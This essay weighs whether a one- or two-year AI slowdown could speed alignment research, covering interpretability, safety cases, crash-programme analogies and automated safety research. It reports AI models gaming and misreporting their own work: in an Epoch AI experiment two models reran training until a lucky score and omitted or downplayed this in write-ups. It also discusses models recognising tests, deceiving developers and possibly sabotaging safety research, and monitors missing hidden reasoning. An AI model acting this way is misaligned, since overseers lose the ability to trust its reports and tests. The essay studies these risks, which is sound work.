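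Interpretability teams at two leading companies are moving towards practical uses like these. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning may miss more.

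A slowdown of 12 to 24 months fits that schedule well. In the first year, companies could add detectors that read a model's internals to their monitoring, use them in every audit, and measure whether they catch planted problems that other methods miss. In the second year, they could test the detectors on several generations of models and examine the model's internals when investigating most of the serious incidents. Once developed, a routine check would take days, have a known error rate, and not require a specialist to invent a new method for each model.

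A complete "brain scan" is much less likely in that time. In 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, so in 2030 at the earliest. A two-year slowdown starting in early 2027 would end before 2030. He also set Anthropic the easier goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He thought a lead of one or two years could determine whether a working scan arrives before transformative AI.

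### Writing safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For an AI model, the developer would explain what could go wrong, why it thinks this is unlikely, and what would limit the harm if it happened anyway.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this. Its discussion of misalignment rests on eight claims, one of which is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. The report gives four arguments for that claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misalignment, a review of the models' actual training, and the results of the alignment assessment. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including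 that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

This structure lets reviewers attack one claim at a time, but only if they can see the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts and METR did not change its conclusions. Ball quotes Amodei's admission about such reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Giving evaluators the same access as employees should help with this.

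Writing a first safety case for every frontier model would take months. In the first year, companies and outside reviewers could agree on a common format and state in advance what evidence would make them withdraw a model. In the second year, reviewers could judge the cases by comparing their predictions with the incidents that occurred. But a safety case cannot be stronger than the tests behind it, so progress would depend on better audits and more realistic tests, which extra staff to write the document could not replace.

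### Separating safety research from capability research

Much of this work would also make AI models more useful. A model that stops cheating on programming tasks writes better programs, and cleaner training data often improves performance. A rule that reserves computing power for safety research therefore has to account for work that improves both safety and usefulness.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop it to make models follow human wishes. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that this and similar projects improved capabilities so much that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this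 way, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT drew on techniques from InstructGPT and WebGPT, a project some researchers had joined because they expected models that could look things up to be more honest.

Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, thinks it mattered less to ChatGPT's success than the essay claims, and that training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect. Against this view, the essay cites the InstructGPT comparison, in which the much larger model had been trained on examples. Either way, the researchers' intentions are a poor guide to the effects of their work.

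The six tasks differ in how much they overlap with capability research. Repairing training tasks and screening data probably help capabilities the most. Audits, realistic tests and safety cases help less directly, mainly by letting a company release a model with more confidence. The effect of interpretability is harder to predict, because someone who understands how a model solves a problem may also see how to make it solve the problem better.

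The AI Futures Project's remedy is to require companies to publish the research they count towards their safety share. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold particular details, but the auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability advances were published.

Publication would also let researchers elsewhere check a new auditing method, and let smaller companies use it without paying to develop it again. But foreign rivals would get the capability advances too, which could shorten the lead that makes a slowdown possible. Publishing tests also makes them easier for future models to recognise, since developers train models on text from the internet. CNAS notes evidence that researchers' discussions of misalignment can even contribute to misalignment when they appear in training data. Companies could publish their methods and overall results, share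 the test questions and planted goals only with auditors and other safety teams, and keep all of this material out of training data.

The AI Futures Project considers another approach about as good as publication. Auditors would confirm that the reserved computing power went to safety research, and estimate how much the company would gain by adding any capability insights to its best models. Regulators could then adjust the share of computing power that the company must reserve. This would keep sensitive results private, but it would depend on auditors who can recognise a valuable capability advance, and the people best qualified to do that mostly work for the companies they would be auditing.

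## Alignment problems that more effort may not speed up

Radar and the Y2K repairs are well known partly because they worked. Historians write more about crash programmes that succeed than about those that fail, so anyone who learns from famous examples will overestimate the next one's chance of success. Suppose governments launch 40 crash programmes and 10 succeed. If historians write about nine of the successes and six of the failures, a reader of all 15 histories will conclude that 60% succeed, when the true figure is 25%.

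Even the radar story includes a failure. The Air Ministry first asked about a beam that could disable aircraft, and more money and more physicists would not have produced one.

### The search for an HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, later named HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial of a candidate began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. In 1997 President Bill Clinton set a new goal of a vaccine within ten years and announced a research centre to pursue it, but no candidate has yet protected people well enough for regulators to approve it.

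These were the main trials that tested whether a vaccine prevented infection:

| Trial | Participants | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX, mainly North America | 5,403 | 1998–2003 | No protection |
| AIDSVAX, Thailand | 2,546 | 1999–2003 | No protection |
| RV144, Thailand | 16,402 | 2003–2009 | 31% fewer infections |
| Step, mainly the Americas | 3,000 | 2004–2007 | No protection, and more infections among some vaccinated men |
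| HVTN 505, United States | 2,504 | 2009–2013 | No protection |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | 5,404 | 2016–2020 | No protection |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | About 2,600 | 2017–2021 | No significant protection |
| Mosaico, the Americas and Europe | About 3,900 | 2019–2023 | No protection |

The one encouraging result came from the RV144 trial and rested on a small number of infections, 51 among people who received the vaccine and 74 among those who received a placebo. A single attempt to build on it took over ten years. Researchers spent the next seven years adapting the vaccine to the strain common in southern Africa and preparing a trial there, then more than three years finding out that the new version did not work.

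Vaccine designers usually try to reproduce the immune response to natural infection. Most people who catch measles recover and are then immune for life, so a measles vaccine only has to provoke the same response without causing the disease. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so researchers did not know which immune response a vaccine should produce. The virus also mutates so fast that a response to one strain often fails against another.

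The trials were also slow because researchers had to vaccinate thousands of healthy people and wait for some of them to catch HIV in ordinary life. More volunteers would have shortened the wait somewhat, but each new design still depended on the last trial's results.

Work on HIV drugs went much faster. American regulators approved the first one, AZT, in March 1987, and combinations of drugs cut American AIDS deaths by more than 40% between 1996 and 1997. Doctors could measure the virus in a patient's blood and see within weeks whether a combination was working. One drug, lenacapavir, now does close to what people had wanted from a vaccine. It is injected twice a year, and in a trial that reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 women who received it caught HIV.

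So the effort against HIV achieved a great deal, though mostly not in the way Heckler had forecast. AI developers may likewise reduce the danger more by monitoring and confining their models than by aligning them, at least while the models are weak enough to confine.

### The 1971 cancer programme

The National Cancer Act of 1971 gave the National Cancer Institute much more money. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary, but the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third because fewer people smoke, doctors find some cancers earlier, and treatments have improved.

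In 1971, scientists did not know how normal cells become cancerous, and they were looking for one cure for what turned out to be many diseases. The National Cancer Institute searched hard for viruses that cause human cancer and found few. But Robert Gallo's laboratory was one of those that learned to work with such viruses, and in 1984 it showed that HIV causes AIDS. A crash programme that misses its goal can still train people and develop tools that others need later.

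Choosing only failures as examples can mislead as badly as choosing only successes. Cancer research looked like a failure in 1976 and looks like a partial success today, and childhood leukaemia, which killed most patients in the 1960s, is now usually curable. It would be fairer to choose past programmes by what their organisers knew at the start, before looking at how they ended. Radar engineers and Y2K programmers knew what would work and could test it quickly, while HIV vaccine researchers had neither advantage. Four programmes are too few to prove a rule, but they are a reason to ask whether researchers working on a given alignment problem know what would work and can test it quickly.

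### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI began a crash programme on the hardest part of alignment in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes the company's warning that such AI could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time.

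The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold their team into its wider research. OpenAI described the move as a closer integration that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike, however, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark Fortune (2024) repeated that August when it listed eight more departures.

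About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The promise was also vague, and one source quoted by Quartz did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the computing power it set aside for safety would have become a smaller share of the company's total. The promise covered 20% of the computing power available in mid-2023, and AI companies have been adding chips very quickly. If a company's total tripled every year, 20% of the original amount would be under 7% of the total after one year and about 0.25% after four. A safety commitment needs to be a percentage of whatever computing power the company has at the time.

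Superalignment failed mainly because OpenAI did not stay committed to it. OpenAI ended the team less than a quarter of the way through its planned four years, so nobody knows what it would have achieved by July 2027. Governments funded HIV vaccine research for decades, but researchers still have not produced a vaccine. A slowdown in which regulators enforced a minimum safety share could prevent another safety program from being abandoned early, but it would not help with a problem that, like the HIV vaccine, remains unsolved despite sustained funding.

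### Whether results carry over to stronger models

Developers can test an alignment method only on the models they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares argue that no amount of testing can overcome this limit. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Alignment has to hold after that point, but all the safe tests happen before it.

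They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could try to trick a model into believing it had real power. But a model that falls for the trick is less capable than the models they are worried about, and being told it has a weapon is different from having built one. Developers could also examine a model's internals to try to predict what it would do if it had real power, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, which nobody could fully test in advance.

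Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get something right without a full test, as with space probes. The James Webb Space Telescope is another example. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ended the mission, and nobody could rehearse the whole unfolding in space, but it worked in January 2022. The engineers understood the physics very well, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory. Even with that understanding, the telescope launched more than a decade later than first planned.

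A good theory can also fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. Newton's laws predicted almost everything astronomers could observe, apart from small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers identified that drift in 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915. Someone who used Newton's laws to aim a cargo travelling close to the speed of light would have missed the target, but the same laws were accurate enough to send people to the Moon. Whether a tested theory of alignment holds for the next few generations of AI depends largely on how much those systems differ from the ones it was tested on.

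MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go as a reason to expect a large jump in AI ability. Within a year, Go AI went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one. If general ability rose that fast, developers would have few intermediate models to learn from. So far language models have improved through many versions, and companies could study each one, but recursive self-improvement could end this gradual progress.

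A slowdown could help by keeping the steps between models small. Before training each new model, researchers could predict how well their safety methods will work on it, then check. A new model every three months would allow eight such predictions in two years. Under a full pause, researchers could still run a version of this test on existing models, by developing a method on models from 2024 and then trying it on models from 2025 and 2026. Behavioural tests would already have a poor record. They became less informative between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 because the newer model recognised them as tests far more often.

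Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that the problem is a reason for cautious companies to save their lead if they cannot get a global pause. They would stop just before superintelligence and do their alignment research on the models they had by then, because the results would need to generalize the least. He calls this plan dangerous. It also gives them only as much time as their lead, which may be a few months.

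### Judging work that people cannot check

Training on human ratings stops working when a model does something the raters cannot evaluate, such as writing a million lines of code or proposing a design for its successor. The model then learns to produce work that looks good to the raters.

The Superalignment team studied a small version of this problem. In a December 2023 paper, its researchers trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2, then compared the result with GPT-4 trained on correct answers. A score of 0% meant that GPT-4 did no better than the weaker model, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Their best method scored nearly 80% on standard language tasks. Ordinary training scored only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, a task closer to how companies shape a model's behaviour.

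Those results arrived within five months, so more staff and money can clearly speed up some of this research. But the researchers warned that their set-up was easier than the real problem in some ways. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. The experiment also measured whether the pupil could do the task, but a superintelligence might be able to do it and choose not to.

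Another proposal is for two copies of a model to debate while a person judges. The judge would only have to recognise the better argument, not solve the problem. This works if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Researchers can test that on questions with known answers, but nobody can be sure it will still hold when the debaters are much cleverer than the judge.

### Good values and good behaviour

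A model that shares its developers' values can give the same test answers as one that has learned to behave well when someone is watching. Audits can find goals that researchers have planted, and examining a model's internals can help, but neither yet shows what a model would do if it no longer had to obey anyone.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that alignment is "not about loving humanity" and requires only robust, reasonable compliance. It also ranks detecting bad behaviour above preventing it, and holds that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. Compliance is easier to specify than love, and testers can measure it, so it would be a better target for a crash programme. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that compliance by a system people can switch off is weak evidence of how a system they can't switch off would behave. The two sides disagree mainly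 about whether people would keep enough power to enforce compliance.

### How much evidence would be enough

Statistics can show how rare a known kind of failure is. If a developer runs n independent tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Three million clean tests would support a claim of less than one failure in a million. Reaching that number is not very hard, since Anthropic has already searched far more transcripts than that. But the calculation covers only situations like those in the tests, and transcripts of a model writing code in an office do not include the situation in which a model could really take over.

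For that situation, developers would need reasons to believe that the model's good behaviour will continue. There is no agreement on what those reasons would be, so it is hard to know when the work is finished. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work.

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel's summary of his views in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

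Several weak approaches might add up to a strong one. If four approaches each had a 30% chance of working and succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one works would be 76%. If they all depended on the same assumption and so succeeded or failed together, it would stay at 30%. Developers would also have to know which one had worked. HIV researchers could find that out from a trial, but developers cannot safely run a full trial of a superintelligence.

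### Three views of what more effort can do

Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make it very small. The best evidence for his view is that today's models already deceive, cheat and cooperate against their developers' wishes, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. Researchers can also fail and try again, as with the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage and led to repairs within weeks. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* attributes a similar outlook to Anthropic, including the beliefs that quick experiments work better than clever thinking ahead and that aligning superintelligence is probably not that hard.

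Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei compares the 2023 models to bacteria, but a critic could use the same comparison against learning about superintelligence from the 2026 models.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the lack of safe retries matters more than the lack of time. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* they write that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but even three hundred years without retries would probably end in agreement on a wrong answer. Their example is astronomy, where scholars believed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, until telescope observations forced them to change their minds. Even an HIV vaccine is an easier problem by this standard, because researchers survived every failed trial and learned from it.

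The incidents of 2026 were, in a sense, chances for developers to try again. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports Amodei's view that developers get chances to learn, because OpenAI had several weeks of warning signs beforehand but overlooked them.

A third view is that nobody can predict when the breakthroughs will come, because the science is too young. Someone might have a good idea next year, or decades of effort might not be enough. This view is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but it still implies that a slowdown of any given length might not help.

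The six tests for crash programmes come out differently under each view:

| Test | Amodei | Yudkowsky and Soares | Breakthroughs cannot be dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aim? | Mostly, fewer of the failures seen today | No, nobody can specify it for a superintelligence | Not until someone has the right idea |
| Quick check? | Yes, on present models | No, the decisive test could kill everyone | Only for intermediate results |
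| Divisible? | Largely | Very little without a theory | Across approaches, less within each |
| Fixed waits? | Training runs | The time a theory takes to mature | Unknown |
| People and tools? | Some, and more each year | Hardly any | Some, perhaps on the wrong approach |
| Outsiders needed? | Evaluators | Governments, to stop anyone from building it | Funders who will wait |

If Amodei is right, a well-funded year or two could achieve most of what he hopes for. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the same money would produce better-behaved models and possibly false confidence, and the slowdown would mainly be useful as time to arrange a much longer halt.

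If no one can predict when the breakthroughs will come, research leaders should fund many different approaches, including theoretical ones that show nothing for years, and avoid promising a result by the end of the slowdown. Such a promise would push researchers towards whatever they can finish in time. It would also make steady but incomplete progress look like failure at the deadline, when funders are most likely to leave.

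## Using AI systems to do the safety research

Hiring and training more safety researchers will matter much less if AI systems do most of the research. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, expects this if a slowdown starts late, more than half of the available resources go to safety, and models could make research over ten times faster. He thinks the main limits on progress would then be how capable a model people can trust with the work and how well they can understand its findings.

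Kwa concludes that good management of a pause matters more than its length. If a government imposed a pause late, he would prefer one year with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in charge to three years under the average head of an AI company. The manager would use the most capable models that are still trustworthy, which might mean leaving out the newest. As safety research improved, the manager could gradually use more capable ones. Kwa thinks good management could make this research more than ten times faster than bad management would.

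He illustrates the choice of model with invented figures for the speed of research and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe. The last column below follows from his figures.

| Model | Speed of research | Risk per year | Risk of doing 20 years' worth of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times normal | 0.2% | 0.4%, over two years |
| Middle | 20 times normal | 1% | 1%, over one year |
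| Strongest | 40 times normal | 5% | 2.5%, over six months |

The weakest model is the safest one to use for the research, but it needs two years to finish. The length of the slowdown therefore matters even under Kwa's assumptions, because a longer slowdown lets a manager choose a safer model.

One critic replied that models will probably become dangerous before they can make alignment research even twice as fast. Kwa thinks models' research skills are improving faster than their misbehaviour is getting worse or their ability to hide sabotage is growing. He would change his mind if misalignment got worse while "research taste", the ability to choose good questions and experiments, stopped improving. Experiments in 2026 suggest that at least part of research taste is improving quickly, but that year's security incidents make it harder to judge whether misalignment is getting worse.

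### Which steps AI speeds up

A research project has roughly six steps, although researchers often have to go back to an earlier one.

| Step | Help from AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Little |
| Designing experiments | A lot if a score shows progress, less otherwise |
| Writing code | A lot, but unevenly |
| Running experiments | Saves staff time, but each computation takes as long as before |
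| Interpreting results | Some, with frequent mistakes |
| Checking the work | Finds many faults, but people still have to judge them |

The best figures on coding and running experiments come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that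 runs finished models.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the agents. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

A small experiment produced a similar number. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the task had an unusually clear score, the script's running time, and the gain could be smaller on research that is harder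 to score.

Neither figure is close to the tenfold speed-up in Kwa's scenario, though future models may get there.

### Designing experiments

When a model both designs an experiment and writes the code, bad code can ruin a good design, which makes the model's skill at design hard to judge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore separated the two jobs. One model described each experiment and interpreted the results, while another, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks were in AI research, including some alignment work, and each attempt was allowed 40 hours of computing on a single chip. *TasteVal* compared 20 models with the best human attempt at each task, drawn from 24 experts working under the same conditions.

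The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, the model would need about 17. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of accelerating. Much of the recent gain has therefore come from reaching the same results sooner.

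Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Every major component was already in the published literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required a new one.

### Choosing questions and interpreting results

Agents contribute much less to deciding what to study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same title, found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote. Outside AI research, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

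In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole project without a score to measure their progress. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments, and had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

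The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

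AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts. They raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them alongside trivial ones. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of changing the research, and they left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew an AI had written what they were grading. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way.

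A third experiment, by the research group Epoch AI, had a clear score but required a new idea (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

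Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score better, even though their reasoning indicated that this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the human method did better but did not fully match it either.

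### When checking becomes the slowest step

Suppose a safety project takes 100 working days, and AI makes the coding and the experiments ten times faster.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 10 | 10 |
| Designing experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Writing code | 35 | 3.5 |
| Running experiments | 25 | 2.5 |
| Interpreting results | 10 | 10 |
| Checking the work | 10 | 10 |
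| Total | 100 | 46 |

The project goes only 2.2 times as fast, as Amdahl's formula predicts when 40% of the work does not speed up. If the AI's reports were so unreliable that checking them took twice as long, the speed-up would fall to 1.8 times. If AI instead made everything except checking ten times faster, the project would take 19 days, and people would spend more than half of it checking. Unless checking also became faster, the project could go ten times as fast only if every other step took no time.

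Agents can also work on many projects at once, which makes the problem worse. If 20 researchers only check results, and each check takes one researcher ten days, they can check 500 results in a year of 250 working days. If agents produce 2,000 results, three quarters will go unchecked. AI models already find software flaws much faster than people can review them.

Even AI-generated results that seem easy to check can be published with errors. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and its consequences, and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reported. Mathematicians can at least follow a proof line by line or check it with a computer program. Checking an experiment on an AI model may require running it again, and even then experts may disagree about what the result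 means.

Managers can make checking faster by deciding in advance what a result must include. In *TasteVal*, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied when they repeated an experiment, and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this. A manager could require every agent to measure it, report every run, and submit code that another agent can use to reproduce the result. People could then spend their time judging whether the experiment answers the right question.

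### Why alignment is harder to automate

Companies can train models well on tasks with a clear score, and many capability tasks have one, such as the speed of a program. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of their tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the score visible, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who could not see it.

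Alignment researchers often disagree about which work is worth doing. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare proposals for experiments, and their first judgements matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. It then had them discuss their scores and kept the comparisons they felt sure about. Researchers agreed with the resulting answers about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%. A company could train a model to match such judgements more closely, but the model would only learn to propose what today's researchers like, which is a poor guide if the field has the wrong approach.

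Mistakes are also harder to notice in alignment research than in capabilities research. If a new method for improving capabilities is flawed, researchers can usually tell because the model fails to improve, but a flawed alignment method may produce a misaligned model that passes every test.

Some safety research does have clear scores. Chen and colleagues found that AI agents have already outperformed people at reducing several well-measured alignment failures. Kirgis and colleagues mention another experiment in which agents beat human researchers at training a stronger model with a weaker model's help, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team studied. Agents could also search for planted goals, repair training tasks and test data filters. A crash programme of human researchers would also speed up most of these tasks. AI therefore helps most where the prospects were already good, and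 less with finding out whether results will carry over to much stronger models.

If AI development continued at full speed, safety could fall further behind, because AI would speed up capability research more than the hardest alignment research. A slowdown could prevent that by making companies use their automated researchers mainly for safety.

### When the researcher may be misaligned

An AI system that does not share its developers' goals might do flawed safety research on purpose. A system with no plan to cause harm could also do flawed research if training had rewarded it for reports that look convincing. The overstated results in Epoch AI's experiment are closer to this second problem. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and Jaffe and Sherburn's AI auditor found none in the final submissions of the four leading models they checked, though the two researchers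 had carefully designed their tasks to limit it.

Flawed safety research is especially dangerous because developers may use it to decide whether to trust the next model. If that model does the next round of research, one missed error can affect all later work.

Developers can reduce the risk by having older, more trusted models review the work and by asking several models to repeat important experiments independently. They can also test the reviewers with planted errors, as with training tasks. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of serious errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent. But two AI models with similar training may miss the same errors, in which case the second review would add little. People should therefore do at least some of the checking, especially before giving a more capable model a larger role.

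Research can continue with a less capable model. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that the chips allocated to Astra in the training work it analysed fell by 59% over the next week. Researchers moved other work onto those chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures don't measure the value of the research, but they suggest that researchers can adapt quickly when their best model is unavailable.

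### The optimists' reply

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It says it already has a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it admits it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities.

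Optimists can point out that evidence about AI's weaknesses goes out of date quickly. Companies have already released better models than those that failed in the studies by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

AI's record in mathematics gives reason to doubt that it will remain unable to produce new ideas for long. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model, which produced a result on the problem. *Q* (2026), a METR note on whether AI is speeding up discovery, cautions that a simple prompt can hide the human expertise used to choose the problem, train the model and verify the answer. In alignment research,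 people struggle with two of these tasks, choosing the problem and verifying the answer.

The optimists also have to explain how AI systems would get better at research during a slowdown. If their efficiency at designing experiments kept doubling every three months, it would be 16 times higher after a year. A pause would prevent most of that gain, which is one reason some people would rather slow down later, when better models exist.

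Researchers could still get more from existing models. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though this gain could be due to chance. The longer thinking also raised the cost by 53%. Kwa suggests training models on data made specifically for alignment research, which might make them faster at that work without making them less safe.

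Lifland remains unconvinced and calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". Companies could make those plans more concrete before a slowdown begins by copying the design of Kirgis and colleagues' study. They could give agents alignment questions that researchers have answered but not yet published, then record how good the agents' answers are and how long experts take to find the mistakes.

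## Defence against pandemics, and the example of Operation Warp Speed

Defence against pandemics needs factories, clinical trials and changes to buildings, and AI systems can speed up this work far less than research done on a computer. Pandemic defence matters for a slowdown because AI models might help someone make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

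Researchers disagree about how much models help. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the measured effect was not significant in mid-2025, but that models have since improved on every biology benchmark, including tests of practical laboratory know-how. They also argue that attackers mostly lack knowledge, while defenders mostly lack physical things such as factories and equipment. If so, better models will help attackers sooner than defenders.

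Operation Warp Speed is the best recent example of a government trying to get such physical things made in a hurry.

### How the programme saved time

Developing a vaccine usually takes about ten years. In 2020 the United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was released.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the genetic sequence |
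| 13 January | Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it |
| 15 May | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | Moderna's final-stage trial begins |
| 9 November | Pfizer reports that its vaccine is more than 90% effective |
| 16 November | Moderna reports 94.5% |
| 11 December | The American drug regulator authorises Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use |

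Designing the vaccine took two days, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Nearly all the remaining time was spent testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it, and Operation Warp Speed tried to shorten this stage. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

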